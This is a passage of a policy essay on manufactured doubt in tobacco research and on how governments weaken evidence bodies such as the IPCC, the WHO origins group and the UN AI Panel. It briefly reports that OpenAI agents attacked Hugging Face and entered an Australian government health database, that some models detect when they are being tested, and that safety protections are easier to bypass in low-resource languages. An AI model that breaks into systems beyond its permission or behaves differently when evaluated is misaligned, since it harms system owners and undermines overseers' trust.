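In November 2026 the Panel also published a brief on capacity, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. The Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models, and that task-specific tools have produced documented benefits in health and agriculture. It also found that users can get round safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Governments that put capacity first therefore have a reason to care about safety too, because a model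 that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language their citizens speak.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tammsaar passed on a challenge to delegates to bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restating principles. The leader of the session on safe AI reported a suggestion to match the Panel's seven working groups to the Dialogue's four themes, so that each discussion starts from relevant evidence. That would be an easy improvement, but governments would still have no decision to take. They also have little time to add one. Participants in a July forum told Tanner and colleagues that the General Assembly has so far authorised the Dialogue to meet only once more.

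## How industries keep a settled question open

When a government waits for stronger evidence, the companies it might regulate have a reason to make the evidence look weak. Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that a company promotes about a finding its own experts accept or independent research has established. The tobacco industry left the fullest record of this practice because US lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents in the 1990s.

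### The methods

Companies can pay for research that competes with an unwelcome finding. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero's chapter for the European Environment Agency, quotes notes from a 1988 meeting of the British tobacco industry. The notes describe plans for teams of scientists around the world to "keep the controversy alive" about second-hand smoke. Also in 1988, three American tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Between 1989 and 1993, its scientific advisers reviewed projects worth $11.2 million, 70% of which studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A board of tobacco executives chose another $4 million of projects, nearly two thirds of which concerned second-hand smoke.

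Industry-funded research can mislead even if every measurement is correct. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes how researchers funded by the industry combined data from workplaces that restricted smoking with data from workplaces that did not. This made exposure to secondhand smoke at work look low compared with exposure at home, and the industry used the result to oppose workplace smoking bans.

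Research is more persuasive if readers don't know who controlled it. Monsanto's hidden role in the glyphosate review had a precedent in Japan, where a tobacco industry law firm managed a study of smokers' spouses. The published paper named Peter Lee, an industry consultant, as its only author, and acknowledged tobacco funding but not the lawyers' role. One of the Japanese investigators, who had not known about the paper, later showed that the paper left out data and that the full data changed its conclusion.

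A company can also demand proof that no study could supply. In the 1990s the tobacco industry campaigned for "sound science", arguing that studies of disease in human populations can never prove a cause. Philip Morris promoted "good epidemiology practices", under which governments would ignore any exposure that did not at least double the risk of a disease. UCSF (2001) describes the seemingly independent seminars that spread this idea between 1994 and 2000. A much smaller increase in risk can kill thousands of people if millions breathe the smoke, so a rule that sounds like sensible caution about weak evidence could lead governments to ignore those deaths.

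Other methods target the people who assess the evidence. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how the tobacco industry, working through third parties, used advertisements, lawsuits and pressure on Congress to cut off research funding for Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher and co-author of the paper. Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer, wrote newspaper articles attacking the World Health Organization's priorities, many timed to coincide with its annual assembly. For the World Health Organization's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), a committee of outside experts found documents showing that tobacco companies paid him. Dietrich denies that the industry ever paid him for his work.

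A company that is losing the scientific argument can move the dispute to courts or political bodies. After the US EPA classed second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in 1992, the tobacco industry sued and won on procedural grounds in 1998, which left the assessment in doubt until 2002. Tobacco companies also lobbied the UN's food agency and delegates from developing countries, presenting tobacco control as a concern of rich countries. The argument appealed to these delegates partly because their farmers stood to lose income, and the committee advised the WHO to address that loss as well as the lobbying.

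### The campaign against IARC's study of passive smoking

In 1988 IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, began the largest European study of passive smoking and lung cancer. Researchers at 12 centres in seven countries interviewed 650 lung cancer patients and 1,542 people without the disease. None of them had smoked more than 400 cigarettes in their lives. *Multicenter case-control study of exposure to environmental tobacco smoke and lung cancer* (1998) reports the main results.

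| Exposure | Relative risk (odds ratio) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse who smoked | 1.16 | 0.93–1.44 |
| Smoke at work | 1.17 | 0.94–1.45 |
| Smoke in childhood | 0.78 | 0.64–0.96 |

The best estimate from IARC's study was that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by 16%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 7% lower risk to a 44% higher one. Because that range includes no effect, the result was not statistically significant, which is very different from evidence that there is no effect. *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke*, which pooled earlier research, put the extra risk for a woman living with a smoker at 24%. By my calculation, if that figure was right, a study as precise as IARC's would still have missed statistical significance about half the time.

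The childhood result looks protective and is statistically significant. The researchers concluded only that childhood exposure was not associated with lung cancer. That is a reasonable reading of one odd result among several comparisons, but the industry could quote it.

Philip Morris had been preparing for the study since 1993, when its staff feared a "political bombshell in Europe". Its documents list four aims: to delay the study, affect the wording of its conclusions, neutralise any damaging results and counteract their influence on governments and employers. It formed a task force with five other tobacco companies.

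The companies first hoped to stop the study by influencing IARC's budget, but they dropped the idea because they judged the possibility "extremely limited". IARC's money came from 16 governments, so no single donor could easily end the work. The UN AI Panel has four donors, which makes it more exposed to this kind of pressure.

Consultants then approached the researchers, who knew that some of the consultants, including Lee, worked for the industry. But the researchers knew Giuseppe Lojacono, who sent Philip Morris a great deal of information, only as a colleague and former professor of public health. By July 1993 the company had a report that the preliminary results showed a 20–30% increase in risk. The consultants had reason to impress their client, so some of their reports may be unreliable. Paolo Boffetta, who coordinated the study, said that a meeting described in one report never took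 place.

The consultants urged IARC to lower its estimate because some people who say they have never smoked are former smokers. This is a real source of error that a scientist could raise honestly. But the industry's plans show that it wanted to persuade the researchers that their method was inadequate, and worried that its comments might accidentally improve the study. IARC did not make the adjustment.

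In March 1998, seven months before the full study appeared, the *Sunday Telegraph* said on its front page that passive smoking did not cause cancer and accused the WHO of withholding the results. IARC had already published the overall result in a routine report. The WHO called the story false and misleading, but it spread. According to *The Independent*, British American Tobacco, which had helped to place the story, sent it to a newspaper in Bangladesh that refused cigarette advertisements.

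Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million in a single year on its campaign against IARC's second-hand smoke study, and up to $4 million on research. IARC spent $2 million on the study over ten years (Ong and Glantz, 2000, *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke study*).

The World Health Organization committee concluded that the companies had failed to change the study but had probably succeeded in misleading the public about it. When the report came out, a tobacco company told reporters that it had probably been "too aggressive" in the past, according to Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*. Philip Morris admitted that its executives had met in Florida in 1988 but denied that they had aimed to undermine the WHO. IARC classed second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in 2002, and its *Second-hand Tobacco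 Smoke* (2012) assessed the newer evidence.

### What doubt does to public belief

Nobody measured how many people the *Sunday Telegraph* story misled, but psychologists have tested similar messages about climate change. For *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), Sander van der Linden and colleagues asked 2,167 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. Participants then read one or more messages and answered again. One message stated that 97% of climate scientists agree. Another showed a real petition whose organisers say more than 31,000 scientists reject the idea that people are causing global warming, though very few of the signatories are climate scientists.

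| What participants read | Average change in their estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The 97% statement | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The statement, then the petition | +0.5 |
| The statement and a general warning about misleading tactics, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The statement and a detailed warning about the petition, then the petition | +13 |

The petition removed almost all the benefit of an accurate statement. A general warning preserved about a third of that benefit, and a detailed warning preserved about two thirds. The researchers measured these changes immediately, so the results provide little evidence about what people believe a month later.

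Warnings can also work without naming the claim people will later see. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) told some of their 392 participants how cigarette advertisements had used doctors to suggest that experts disagreed about smoking. The same petition then had no detectable effect on those participants' estimates of how much climate scientists agreed.

Telling people about a scientific consensus changes their estimate of how much scientists agree more than it changes their own beliefs about the subject. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. They found that it raised people's estimates of the agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the facts by only 0.12. A later test with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries found a similar gap and no direct effect on support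 for public action.

An evidence body can use these methods only where scientists agree and it can show how widely they agree. The UN AI Panel could use them for the finding that some models detect when they are being tested, but not for the probability that people will lose control of AI agents.

### What AI companies do in public

Nobody outside the AI companies has an archive like the tobacco documents, so most of the evidence concerns what the companies do in public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to US agencies in 40 consultations about AI. Tobacco companies sent the EPA so many criticisms that they probably delayed its report, and one might have expected AI companies to do the same.

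In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies control regulators through an advantage in information. They also suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, but counting citations can't show a motive or what lobbyists say in private meetings. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025.

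Businesses cited their own research less often than universities did. When they did cite it, 64% of the papers were preprints, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, so it justifies little more than further investigation.

Company money also reaches research that looks independent. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell examined a 2024 article in which 17 researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI companies, had company ties that the article did not disclose. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Readers needed this information to judge the argument, though its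 omission doesn't show that the argument was insincere.

There is one public allegation that a company discouraged unwelcome findings. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was becoming an advocacy arm. According to the report, staff thought the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's harm to jobs. An OpenAI executive told staff that the company should build solutions to problems as well as publish research on them. If the allegation is true, OpenAI withheld evidence on an open question, which is serious but different from denying a settled one.

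Opponents of new rules have spent far more on elections. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reported that political groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were trying to block state AI rules and punish legislators who supported them. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises a more precise account of OpenAI's role in the largest network, Leading the Future, which Sledge (2026) published in The Intercept as *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to the summary, Sledge traced much of the network's money to an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors rather than the company.

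Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, which favours AI safeguards, together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate who had written an AI safety bill in New York. He lost. At least some of the advertisements against him attacked his earlier job at the data company Palantir rather than the evidence for his bill. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI groups lost in the general election.

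Leading the Future says it wants one national framework instead of different rules in each state. OpenAI also told the White House in March 2025 that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group linked to Public First in February 2026, and said that vast resources had gone to opponents of AI safeguards. The AI companies therefore don't form a single lobby, unlike the tobacco companies, which set up a joint task force against IARC.

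The nearest parallel to the attacks on tobacco researchers came in 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit critics, including Encode, a small group that had supported California's SB 53. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill, which he called intimidation. OpenAI replied that Encode had intervened on Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company, and that it wanted to know who was funding its critics. That explains an interest in Encode's funding better than a request for messages about the bill.

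### Doubt, honest dispute and exaggeration

To show that an AI company has manufactured doubt, a critic would need an established finding, evidence that the company knew of it, and public statements that denied it. No public document shows all three for the main risks of AI. Much of the most worrying evidence comes from the companies themselves, including OpenAI's account of how its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the tobacco industry's internal documents came out more than 40 years after its campaign began, so the lack of similar documents about AI is only weak evidence that AI companies have not manufactured doubt.

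A call for better evidence can be a delaying tactic in one dispute and a fair point in another. Casper and colleagues place three quotations side by side: a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 article against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against California's SB 1047. All three ask for better evidence before governments act, and they are hard to tell apart. But the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had documented an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties.

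Most arguments about AI look more like honest disputes than industry efforts to keep a settled question open. Economists with no stake in an AI company disagree about AI's effect on jobs, and forecasters still disagreed about extinction after careful debate. A company can still exploit an honest dispute by quoting only the researchers who support its position, or by opposing disclosure rules that would help resolve the dispute.

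Exaggerated claims about what AI can do are better documented. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed its customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines did most of the work. That October, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, then withdrew the claim when it emerged that the model had found published solutions. Such claims can quickly become true, as Anthropic's refutation of a central hypothesis in computer science showed a year later.

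Critics also accuse company leaders of exaggerating the danger. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued later that year that large companies were promoting fears of extinction to get rules that would burden open-source competitors. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". This change weakens Ng's charge as applied to Altman, since a company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors would have kept asking for it. But it also shows that a leader's call for regulation does not reliably predict what the company will support once a rule looks likely.

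David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, calling its warnings a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had just supported SB 53. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Smaller developers do have some duties under it, but most of the burden falls on Anthropic and its largest competitors, so the law is poorly suited to keeping out start-ups. Anthropic may still gain if the law makes its competitors adopt precautions it already takes.

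## How governments weaken evidence bodies

Governments, like companies, can cast doubt on an evidence body's findings, but they can also cut off much of the data, money and mandate it needs to produce them. They have cut off each of these at bodies older than the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Some of these attempts had little effect, but one has contributed to the lack of a firm answer about where COVID-19 came from.

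### Refusing to welcome a report

At the UN climate conference in Katowice in December 2018, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" the IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5°C, not to "welcome" it. The US State Department explained that welcoming the report would imply endorsing it, although American delegates had joined in approving its summary two months earlier. The conference works by consensus, so it dropped the sentence about the report. A week later the delegates compromised by welcoming the report's "timely completion" and inviting governments to use it.

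The four governments kept an endorsement out of one document, but other governments could still use the report. Britain had asked its official climate advisers to reconsider its target a week after the report came out, and it wrote net zero emissions by 2050 into law in June 2019. At the Glasgow conference in 2021, the four objectors accepted a text stating that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, a figure from the report they had refused to welcome.

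A government that dislikes a finding about AI can hope the subject is left out, which may spare it a public argument over wording. The four points of agreement that the co-chairs drew from the Geneva Dialogue, for example, left out control of AI agents.

### Withholding data

Withholding data does more damage, because experts can't assess records they don't have. In 2021 the World Health Organization set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, whose tasks included studying where COVID-19 came from. The WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China had not shared these when the group reported in June 2025.

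The group concluded that most available evidence suggested that the virus had passed to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. Its chair, the South African virologist Marietjie Venter, said the group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident without the missing information. One of the 27 members resigned the week the report was published, and three others asked for their names to be removed from it.

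The phrase "available evidence" is awkward here because China, one of the governments with the most at stake, decided much of what was available. Outsiders can't tell whether the missing records would support the theory of a laboratory accident or clear the laboratories. If they would clear the laboratories, China has harmed itself by withholding them.

Some important evidence about the origin of Covid-19 became available almost by chance. In early 2023, Chinese researchers uploaded genetic data to an international database. The data came from swabs they had taken at a Wuhan market in January 2020. Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, noticed the files, and she and her colleagues downloaded them before they disappeared. Some swabs that had tested positive for the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This shows that susceptible animals had been at the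 market, which Chinese officials had denied, but it doesn't prove that the animals were infected.

The WHO's group did what it could in its position by listing the information it had requested but not received. The UN AI Panel could do the same with companies. It cannot require OpenAI to disclose the instructions the company gave its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, but it could request them and publish the reply.

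### Ending a mandate

In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The Mechanism found the Syrian government responsible for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group responsible for attacks with mustard agent. In October 2017 it also blamed the government for releasing sarin, a nerve agent, in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April, killing more than 80 people.

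Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the mandate two days before that report came out, and vetoed two more attempts in November. It complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. This was a real weakness, though they had judged the trip too dangerous and had other evidence, including a chemical comparison between the sarin and Syria's own stocks. Russia could have asked for better methods in a renewed mandate, but its vetoes ended the inquiry.

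Supporters of the inquiry then moved it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), where Russia had no veto. OPCW members can decide by a two-thirds majority when they fail to reach consensus, and in June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia opposed the budget for this work in November and lost again, by 99 votes to 27. The team set up to do the work blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in its first report, in April 2020.

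The veto still delayed attribution. When a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018, no international body had a mandate to say who was responsible. The OPCW's team named the attacker in January 2023, almost five years later.

### Leaving and cutting off money

In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving more than 60 international organisations, including the IPCC, the UN's climate convention and the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity. The IPCC replied the next day that participation was open to every UN member, "with or without a formal announcement", so American delegates could return just by attending.

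US officials stayed away from the IPCC's meeting in Bangkok in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) describes a budget shortfall at the meeting and an opening for European countries and China to play bigger roles. A government that leaves a body because of distrust gives its rivals more say over what that body does next.

The lost funding matters more to the IPCC than the empty seat. It spends only about $9 million a year, all of it contributed voluntarily by governments. Its trust fund has shrunk by about 30% in recent years, partly because the United States stopped paying, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. IPCC chair Jim Skea said at the time that there should be enough money to finish the current reports, and that he had no "existential angst".

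Around the time of the June climate talks in Bonn, IPCC official Ermira Fida warned that only 19% of the approved budget for 2026 had arrived, the Pacific news service PINA reported. In November, scientists working on IPCC reports published an open letter about the funding and the timetable (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). Governments have since agreed a budget for 2027.

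The US withdrawal didn't cause all of this. The timetable dispute began two years earlier, and the other donors could easily cover one lost donor's share of a $9 million budget if they wanted to.

### The US vote against the UN AI Panel

The United States began opposing the UN AI Panel rather late. The UN General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 without a vote, which means that no government insisted on one. American diplomats were willing to vote alone that morning. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that they cast the only vote against another text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

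On 12 February 2026, the United States insisted on a vote on appointing the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the US representative objecting to the Panel and the Global Dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to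 dictate".

Because the Panel can't regulate anything, much of this opposition was to what might follow from its reports. The United States also objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which doesn't rule out accepting a differently constituted one.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs both bodies' work, told *Time* in February that the United States had also declined to back the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The report came out anyway, since no government approves its text.

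The American position on the UN's role has hardly changed since. White House adviser Michael Kratsios, who had already rejected global governance of AI in September 2025 and February 2026, returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days after the Panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents. That same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Kratsios said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

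The United States has become more willing to cooperate with governments it chooses. In June, senior State Department official Jacob Helberg saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that 34 countries joined the United States in a pro-growth statement on AI the same month.

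The bigger change came three days after Kratsios's speech, when the United States and China agreed, after a summit in Washington, to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also planned to hold talks on AI by November, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

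Such a channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, which the UN AI Panel could not do. But other countries will learn only what the two governments decide to tell them. The United States still opposes the panel, which provides a shared account of the facts to all 193 UN members.

### What China gains from the Panel

China voted for the Panel's members and asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He criticised unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony" and called for promoting open-source models.

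These positions suit China commercially and diplomatically. Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download, so a UN agenda about giving poorer countries access to AI helps create demand for those models. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the Assembly, and many of them want the same things as China. Whenever the United States votes almost alone, China looks like the more reasonable power with little effort.

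China is meanwhile building its own institutions, which it could turn to if the UN process disappoints it. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. A Chinese state research institute also launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models.

Governments can easily support a panel until it asks them for something. The UN AI Panel's first brief examined the failures of an American company, and the panel's civilian mandate excludes the Chinese armed forces. China has backed the IPCC for decades while opposing particular passages, and it belongs to the WHO, whose experts are still waiting for the Wuhan records. A brief about an incident at Alibaba or DeepSeek would better test China's support for the AI Panel.

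### The case for the objectors

A fair-minded critic could make a good case for the American objections from the record of international bodies, even if the United States also objects because it is ahead in AI and wants to stay there.

Interested parties can capture evidence bodies. Saudi Arabia got accurate figures removed from an IPCC summary, and tobacco companies lobbied delegates at the UN's food agency. Ukraine complained that Russia's nominee to the AI Panel had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Other members work for large technology companies, and the public can't see any member's declaration of interests. Governments that have no veto and can't inspect the safeguards are being asked to place a lot of trust in the Panel.

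An evidence body's powers can also grow after governments have signed up to it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's food standards were voluntary for decades, until a trade agreement gave them legal weight in 1995. A later treaty that required AI rules to follow "the findings of the UN Panel" would likewise give a great deal of power to a body that has none.

Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, has strengthened this argument. In July he said that making recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that when he addressed the Security Council in September, he called for a shared system for reporting incidents and for international agreements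 to promote AI that is safe by design. These are sensible proposals, and he is entitled to hold them as a private citizen. But he was introduced as the Panel's co-chair, so an American diplomat could understandably mistake them for the Panel's recommendations.

The last objection is that most of the governments voting on a global limit would give up little by supporting it. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters but only one of 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. If a limit proved to be a mistake, much of the harm would fall on American companies and on patients waiting for treatments that AI might speed up. Some critics also doubt that the UN could make a limit work. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* points out that UN resolutions would be "effectively impotent" if a major AI power refused to comply.

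These are good reasons to be careful about giving an international body power over AI, but much weaker reasons to oppose one that reviews research. AEI's point that the UN can't enforce anything also weakens the American objection, because a body without enforcement power is unlikely to stifle an industry. The most dramatic interruption to the industry so far came from Washington. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide, and officials reversed it after 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*).

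The risk of capture is also a reason for more involvement. The United States could press for published declarations of interest, and it would have allies. Britain voted for the Panel and urged its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Nearly ten months later, the members haven't published any.

### What keeps a body alive

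Majority rule saved the Syrian inquiry, and it gives the UN AI Panel some protection. The Panel exists despite American opposition because no state has a veto in the General Assembly. But the Assembly may decide the Panel's future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, and the Panel would then need active support from most governments. The IPCC, by contrast, is permanent, but it decides by consensus, so a few governments can hold up its budget or timetable without closing it.

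A body with several funders is harder to defund, which is partly why Philip Morris dropped its idea of trying to cut IARC's budget. But having many funders isn't enough if each can stop paying at will, as the IPCC has found. The Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia Pacific* therefore argues for predictable, treaty-like funding. The OPCW is already funded this way, with each member owing a fixed share of the budget.

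Even compulsory contributions help only if governments pay them. The UN AI Panel depends on "existing resources" for its secretariat, and the UN's largest contributor, the United States, must pay 22% of the regular budget. According to a UN transcript of a press conference, South African journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease asked Secretary-General António Guterres how the UN could support a new panel when it was talking about running out of money in July. Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding funds for something of global interest.

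Four donors have since come forward, but all are rich and any of them can stop paying. Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to particular work. They also want the scientists firmly separated from the UN office that runs the secretariat, because that office has its own policies to promote. Both changes would cost almost nothing. A pool would also make it easier for governments such as India's or Brazil's to contribute small amounts, which would weaken the complaint that rich countries own the Panel.

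Open data can protect a finding even if the body that produced it no longer exists. In 2010 the American physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the standard temperature records, began recalculating global warming from the original measurements. A foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch paid part of the cost. Muller's team found nearly the same warming as the standard records, and he changed his mind. His result probably did more to persuade other doubters than an endorsement by a UN conference could have.

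AI has few records of this kind. The public can't repeat METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI holds the transcripts. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested to the Security Council that companies should have to share the full traces of what their agents do. Companies would need to remove private data and details that could help other attackers. But if independent researchers held copies, neither a company nor its government could later erase the evidence.

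When institutions overlap, one can continue the work if another is blocked or discredited, provided they don't share the same weakness. The OPCW could take over in Syria because its voting rules differed from the Security Council's. The UN AI Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* overlap in subject, but Bengio leads both, so a successful attack on his credibility would damage both. Appointing a different chair for one of them would be a simple precaution. However, having many bodies also lets governments pick whichever gives the most convenient answer, and an organisation in Shanghai and a coalition in Washington will make this easier.

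Scientists can keep contributing to an evidence body after their government stops taking part. Five Americans are helping to write the IPCC's report on cities, due in 2027, and philanthropic money has let them attend meetings in person, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, says that many more authors now come from countries such as China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, which makes the IPCC less dependent on any one country's researchers.

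A government can stop its own employees from taking part in an evidence body's work. In February 2025 the US government kept Kate Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of the IPCC's group on cutting emissions, from attending a meeting in China. The two Americans on the UN AI Panel, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado, have more freedom because they serve in a personal capacity. The US vote against the Panel did not remove them.

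Scientists committed to a review of published research can keep it going for years, but they can do little about evidence that their government or employer withholds. The WHO's advisory group on pathogen origins has included Chinese experts, yet it still did not get the records it sought from Wuhan.
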